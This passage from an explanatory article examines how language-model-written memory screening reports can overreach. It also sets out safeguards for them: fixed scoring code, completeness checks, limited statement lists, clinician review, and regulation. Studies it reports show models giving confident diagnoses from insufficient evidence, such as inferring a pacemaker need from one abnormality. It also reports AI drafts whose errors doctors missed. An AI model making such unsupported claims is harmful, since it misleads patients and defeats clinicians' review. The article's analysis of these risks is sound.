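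The first sentence limits the good news to what the test found. The paragraph then names only the MoCA's gaps that matter for this man. It treats his daughter's account as evidence and gives a time for the appointment, since "consider seeing a professional if concerned" would give the family no new guidance. It does not mention frontotemporal dementia, because rude remarks and a test score are not enough evidence to suggest a disease.

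A 70-year-old who scores 27 at a routine check-up, and whose family has noticed no changes, needs a different paragraph. If someone has asked about changes, the paragraph can say that the test found no sign of a problem and that no further tests are needed for now. It should add that new trouble with memory, behaviour or everyday tasks would be a reason to see a doctor, even after a normal score.

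## Safer reports and who answers for them

Writing the corrected paragraph about the professor took judgement that a model may not show every time. An app or clinic that produces thousands of reports needs a process that limits the damage from the model's errors. In one such design, ordinary code handles the numbers and determines which conclusions the evidence supports, the model helps with the wording, and a qualified person checks the result. Nobody appears to have tested the complete design on MoCA or word-list reports, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

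### From the test sheet to a comparison

The process starts with a form instead of an empty text box. The form has separate fields for the test's name and version, the score, the maximum score, years of schooling, and whether the score already includes the extra point for limited schooling. It would reject a Rey score "out of 12" or a word-list score entered as a MoCA recall score.

The version matters because not every MoCA is scored out of 30. MoCA Cognition scores its version for blind people out of 22 and one of its five-minute versions out of 15. On its website, the company shows how to convert 19/22 into 26/30 but warns that the conversion is unvalidated, so the form should keep the original 19/22.

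A form cannot catch a wrong number that looks plausible. If someone misreads a handwritten 16 as a 10, the form will accept it because 10 is also a valid MoCA score. Having two people enter each score separately would catch many of these mistakes, but it would take more work.

Fixed code then adds up the points and applies the rule for schooling. This prevents the miscounted words that were common when Kang and colleagues let a language model do the counting. But automatic scoring repeats any mistake in its settings for every patient. For example, according to MoCA Cognition's *Terms of Use* (2026), its tablet app, MoCA Solo, uses the clinic's registered location to set the expected answers to the orientation questions. A clinic that moves without updating its address could therefore get wrong scores.

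Next, the code looks up the person's comparison group in a norm table chosen by the clinic. The report names the table and gives the size of the group. This stops a model from silently comparing a woman of 76 with people half her age, but the table may still be a poor match for her. The closest Framingham group had only 14 people, so the code should withhold a z-score when a group is that small.

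### DiAbot, an interviewer joined to a decision tree

*DiAbot* (Alshamlan, 2026) describes a research prototype from August 2026 that divides the work in a similar way. The prototype is a chatbot modelled on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which scores six areas from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe): memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care.

In DiAbot, GPT-4o interviews the person, asks follow-up questions and converts the answers into six scores. The person can see the scores before submitting them. A decision tree, a series of branching rules learned from data, then combines the scores into an overall stage. GPT-4o does not choose the stage, and the program can show which branches led to it.

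Alshamlan trained and tested the tree on 13,290 records from the ADNI research project. The tree gave the official stage for 99.86% of the test records, or all but about six of 3,987. A published rule calculates that stage from the same six scores, so the test measured how well the tree had copied the rule. Alshamlan makes clear that it did not measure diagnostic accuracy. Programming the rule directly might work just as well, but Alshamlan has not yet compared the two. The paper also does not report the tree's size, so it is hard to tell how easily a doctor could read all of it.

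The six scores in those records came from clinicians. To test the interviewer, Alshamlan wrote 80 scripted patient conversations and compared GPT-4o's scores with a human rater's. The scores matched exactly in 76 (95%), and most of the disagreements concerned home and hobbies. Alshamlan was also the only rater and was not blinded, so the result shows that the interview can work but not how often it would go wrong with patients.

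No one has tested the interviewer and the tree together, and no real patient has taken part. DiAbot also lacks an interview with a relative, which the official rating requires because people tend to under-report their difficulties as impairment grows. If the woman forgot to mention her missed bills, the tree could assign her too mild a stage even though its rules were applied correctly.

### A check for missing information

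Before the model writes anything, a fixed rule can check whether the information needed for each conclusion is there. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, tested such a rule on a DeepSeek model's diagnoses of 20 fictional patients, ten with textbook illnesses and ten harder cases. The model correctly diagnosed all of the textbook cases and eight of the harder ones. In the other two, it gave a confident diagnosis from insufficient evidence, with no laboratory results.

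The rule checked for the objective laboratory information that a diagnosis needed. It caught all three overconfident diagnoses without a false alarm, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. That is a good result for such a simple check, but three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate of only about 30%. Yin also reported the result after calibrating the rule, used a single family of models, and personally settled the case that human review had missed.

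Yin also tried replacing the homemade rule with the Alvarado score, an established rule for suspected appendicitis that adds up points for eight findings. If a finding was missing, the program calculated the lowest and highest totals the patient could have. One patient's total could be from 3 to 8, so the program did not support a firm diagnosis. Another's was between 7 and 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing blood count showed.

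The same method works for the woman's MoCA score. With or without the extra point for schooling, it is below 26, so the program can report a positive screen. If someone had typed 25, the final score could be 25 or 26, and the program should ask about the extra point before going further.

A rule can check only for the items on its list. If the designer left out changes in behaviour, the program would not check whether the professor had become rude. An answer can also be wrong, as when someone who has forgotten taking sleeping tablets says they take none. Yin argues that no rule can guarantee completeness for an open-ended problem like diagnosis, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.

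### Limiting what the report can claim

After the check, the program selects statements that the available information supports. The list might include these:

| Statement | What the program needs before using it |
|---|---|
| "The score is below the cut-off of 26." | The total score, the test version, years of schooling, and whether the score includes the extra point |
| "She scored lower than most people of her age and schooling." | A named norm table with a large enough matching group |
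| "Her score has fallen by more than chance would usually explain." | An earlier score on a comparable version, and the test's reliability |
| "She has mild cognitive impairment" or "She has Alzheimer's disease." | A diagnosis from a named clinician, with its date |
| "She should see her doctor about her memory." | A positive screen, or a change that she or a relative has noticed |

The list applies the earlier test for overreach before the report is written. It has no statement about "high risk" because no combination of the woman's scores would support one. It also has no statement that calls impairment "moderate" or "severe" based on a MoCA total. MoCA Cognition acknowledges that it set those two score ranges arbitrarily.

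The model turns the selected statements into clear prose for a doctor or a family. It could still change the meaning by rewriting "below the cut-off" as "impaired", so the program has to compare the final text with the original statements. Printing the statements unchanged would be safer, but the report would read less smoothly.

Even accurate statements can mislead if the most important one comes last. The list of statements can also include claims that go beyond the evidence, as it did when Dutta and colleagues required their models to use a phrase linking eye measurements to Alzheimer's.

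A fixed list can leave out things that the designer never considered but the model may notice, since current models are good at diagnosis. The design can let the model raise some of these in a separate note to the doctor, as questions such as whether the woman's memory trouble began after a new prescription. The doctor can then consider a possibility without it appearing as a finding in the woman's medical record.

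### Whether a reviewer would notice

The last safeguard is a qualified person who reads the report before anyone else does. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a related task, explaining heart ultrasound results to patients. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 60 reports from hospital records, and two clinicians independently checked them.

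The clinicians found one unsupported inference, in which the model concluded from a single abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. This resembles inferring early Alzheimer's from poor recall, since both base a much larger claim on one finding. Sun and colleagues then added explicit prohibitions to the model's instructions.

One error in 60 reports is encouraging, but the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The clinicians rated the recommendations lowest, at an average of 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for data accuracy. They could also check the reports against the original records, whereas someone reviewing the woman's report would have only a few scores, none of which contradicts "early Alzheimer's".

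In the second part of the study, 100 patients read reports that a clinician had reviewed. Their average anxiety, on a scale from 6 to 24, rose from 8.4 to 20.1 after the standard report, then fell to 12.8 after the plain-language one. There was no control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. If plain language does calm people this much, a report that mistakenly tells patients nothing is wrong could be very persuasive.

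Sun and colleagues do not report how many errors the reviewers corrected in those 100 reports, so the study cannot show how well review works in a busy clinic. Other research suggests that doctors miss many errors in fluent AI text. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the flawed drafts unedited.

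Training doctors to use AI does not stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o on six cases, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. That group's average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73%, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice.

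Both studies show that a signature is weak evidence that someone has checked a report, but they used planted errors and simulated cases, so they do not show how often mistakes reach real patients. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short.

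A clinic could make review more effective by showing reviewers the scores and asking for their judgement before revealing the draft. It could also occasionally plant an error in a draft, count how many reviewers notice it, and remove it before release.

Using another language model as the reviewer is cheaper, but it is no substitute for expert review. In the heart-scan study, the model Kimi 2.5 gave the reports an average rating of 18.3 out of 20, compared with 18.2 from the clinicians. Similar averages do not show that Kimi would catch the same errors, and Sun and colleagues did not treat it as a replacement for expert review. Yin also warns that two language models may share weaknesses.

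### How little research has covered safety

The two literature reviews published in 2026 found few studies that measured safety. Of the 11 studies that Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed, only two counted how often models invented content, and none tested a model with new patients as part of their care. One of the two was the study by Zhang, Jethani and colleagues on finding scores in notes. In the other, clinicians checked 60 ChatGPT-3.5 answers to caregivers' questions and found no fabrications. Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using language models for diagnosis, treatment choices or patient education in this field without a clinician's oversight.

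*Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies. Only three addressed safety or clinical risk and one addressed privacy, even though a study needed only to discuss an issue to be counted. None of the 25 systematically evaluated regulation or governance. Seventeen used public datasets, and only seven used data from real clinical settings.

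Both reviews covered research up to April 2026, and many of the models they cover are older than those now in use. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a clinic cannot tell from an upgrade alone how many errors its reports contain or how many its reviewers catch.

### The test owner's conditions

MoCA Cognition owns the test and decides who may use it. Under its current terms, which took effect on 11 November 2026, anyone who interprets the results of the paper test needs certification if training is available in their language. The requirement now explicitly covers interpretation of the total score, which it did not in the December 2025 policy. Health professionals who use only the total score to decide on a referral remain exempt. MoCA Cognition's *Training & Certification* also exempts neuropsychologists and clinicians who have completed a one-year cognitive fellowship.

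Under these terms, an uncertified family doctor could refer the woman because of her total score, but would normally need certification to sign the invented report. The terms do not cover a relative who types a score into a general chatbot, but a company that builds the MoCA into its own product needs MoCA Cognition's permission.

MoCA Cognition also states that no output from its products can by itself establish a diagnosis, identify a disease or assign a level of risk. It tells professionals using Solo not to rely on a single cut-off or present results to patients as diagnoses. The invented report relies on a single cut-off, assigns a risk level and links the woman's score to a disease.

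Certification does not guarantee a good interpretation either. MoCA Cognition, which sells the training and so has an interest in the comparison, reports that 33% of users were acceptably proficient before certification and 79% after one round of training. Even by those figures, about a fifth of trained users were still below the standard. The certification rules partly reflect legal pressure. MoCA Cognition mentioned legal threats from patients and families in a letter announcing mandatory training in 2019.

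### When the software is a medical device

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The FDA updated its interpretation of the law in January 2026. FDA staff explain that software must meet all four of the law's criteria to qualify:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or similar equipment.
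- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that gives a doctor the woman's typed scores, the cut-off and the norm table might meet all four criteria. One that prints "consistent with early Alzheimer's" without showing its reasoning would probably fail the last. Software for her daughter could not qualify for this exclusion, because the daughter is not a health professional. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to patient or caregiver software that meets the definition of a device.

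The new guidance is more lenient in one respect. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will generally not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It would be hard to argue that this exception covers a report that gives Alzheimer's as the only explanation for poor recall.

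The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exclusion for software whose reasoning a professional can review. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis. Under the classification rule adopted in 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. A program that interprets the woman's scores for her diagnosis would probably be a device, but one that only stores and prints them probably would not. The European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation in December 2025.

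Both systems depend heavily on what the maker intends the software to do. A company that sells "AI memory reports" to clinics clearly has a medical purpose, while the maker of a general chatbot can state that the chatbot is not for diagnosis, even though it will write the same report on request. Someone reading the two reports could not tell which came from software that a regulator had checked.

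### Who signs and who pays for a mistake

The American Psychological Association's ethics code makes psychologists responsible for interpreting a test even when they use an automated service to do it. It also requires them to base their opinions on enough information, normally including an examination of the person. A psychologist who signed the invented report without meeting the woman would have trouble satisfying that standard.

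Specialists see a larger role for AI in giving and scoring tests. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Enhancing Neuropsychological Evaluation by Incorporating Generative AI* (2025) is a newsletter commentary by Jeremy Davis and Anthony Rios, not formal guidance. They note that fewer than 6,000 clinical neuropsychologists practise in the United States and argue that software that presents tests and scores spoken answers could shorten waiting times. They would leave clinicians to combine the results with other information and interpret them. *Large language models in neuropsychology* also raises a concern about test security, because people who have seen the questions in advance may score too high.

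OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires businesses to have a qualified professional review medical guidance before offering it to consumers. Neither company stops people from asking about their own or a relative's results.

The companies try to limit their liability. MoCA Cognition disclaims liability for clinical decisions and caps its total liability at the greater of the previous year's fees or 100 Canadian dollars, as far as the law allows. BastionGPT, which drafts MoCA notes, tells clinicians, "you review and sign it." In practice, these arrangements leave most of the responsibility with the clinician who signs, although a court might also hold a company or clinic liable for a badly designed product.

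If the woman's daughter uses a chatbot at home, no clinician signs the report. Only the daughter checks it, and she has no training, norm table or professional duty. Fixed limits on what the software can claim matter most in that situation.

### The woman's report, rewritten

This version uses the same information as the original:

> **Cognitive screening summary**
>
> Patient: female, 76 years, 10 years of education.
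>
> Results: MoCA 24/30. MoCA delayed recall 1/5. Word-list delayed recall 4/15.
>
> Meaning of the total score: A MoCA score of 24 is below the original cut-off of 26, so this is a positive screen. If the 24 does not include the extra point for schooling, the corrected score is 25, which is also below 26. Many people without cognitive impairment score in this range.
>
> Delayed recall: Healthy people often forget most of the five MoCA words. The word-list score needs the name of the list and norms for her age and schooling before anyone can interpret it.
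>
> Information still needed: any change in her memory or daily life; her mood, sleep, medicines and alcohol use; her hearing, sight and first language; any earlier test results; and her learning and recognition scores on the word list.
>
> Limits: These scores alone cannot show whether she has mild cognitive impairment or dementia, what might be causing a problem, or how likely she is to get worse.
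>
> Next step: She should see her family doctor about her memory. It would help to bring a list of her medicines and, if she agrees, someone who knows her well. If she has become confused over hours or days, she needs medical help today.
>
> Reviewed by: [name, profession and date required before release]

The patient details and results repeat the input. The statements about the total score follow from the MoCA's scoring rule and the studies that Islam and Hashem pooled. The remarks on delayed recall are based on the Framingham results and the differences between word lists. The list of missing items is based on what doctors need for a diagnosis. The positive screen justifies the appointment.

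The new report is longer and doesn't give the family a name for the problem, which will frustrate some readers. But the doctor can start with its list of missing information.
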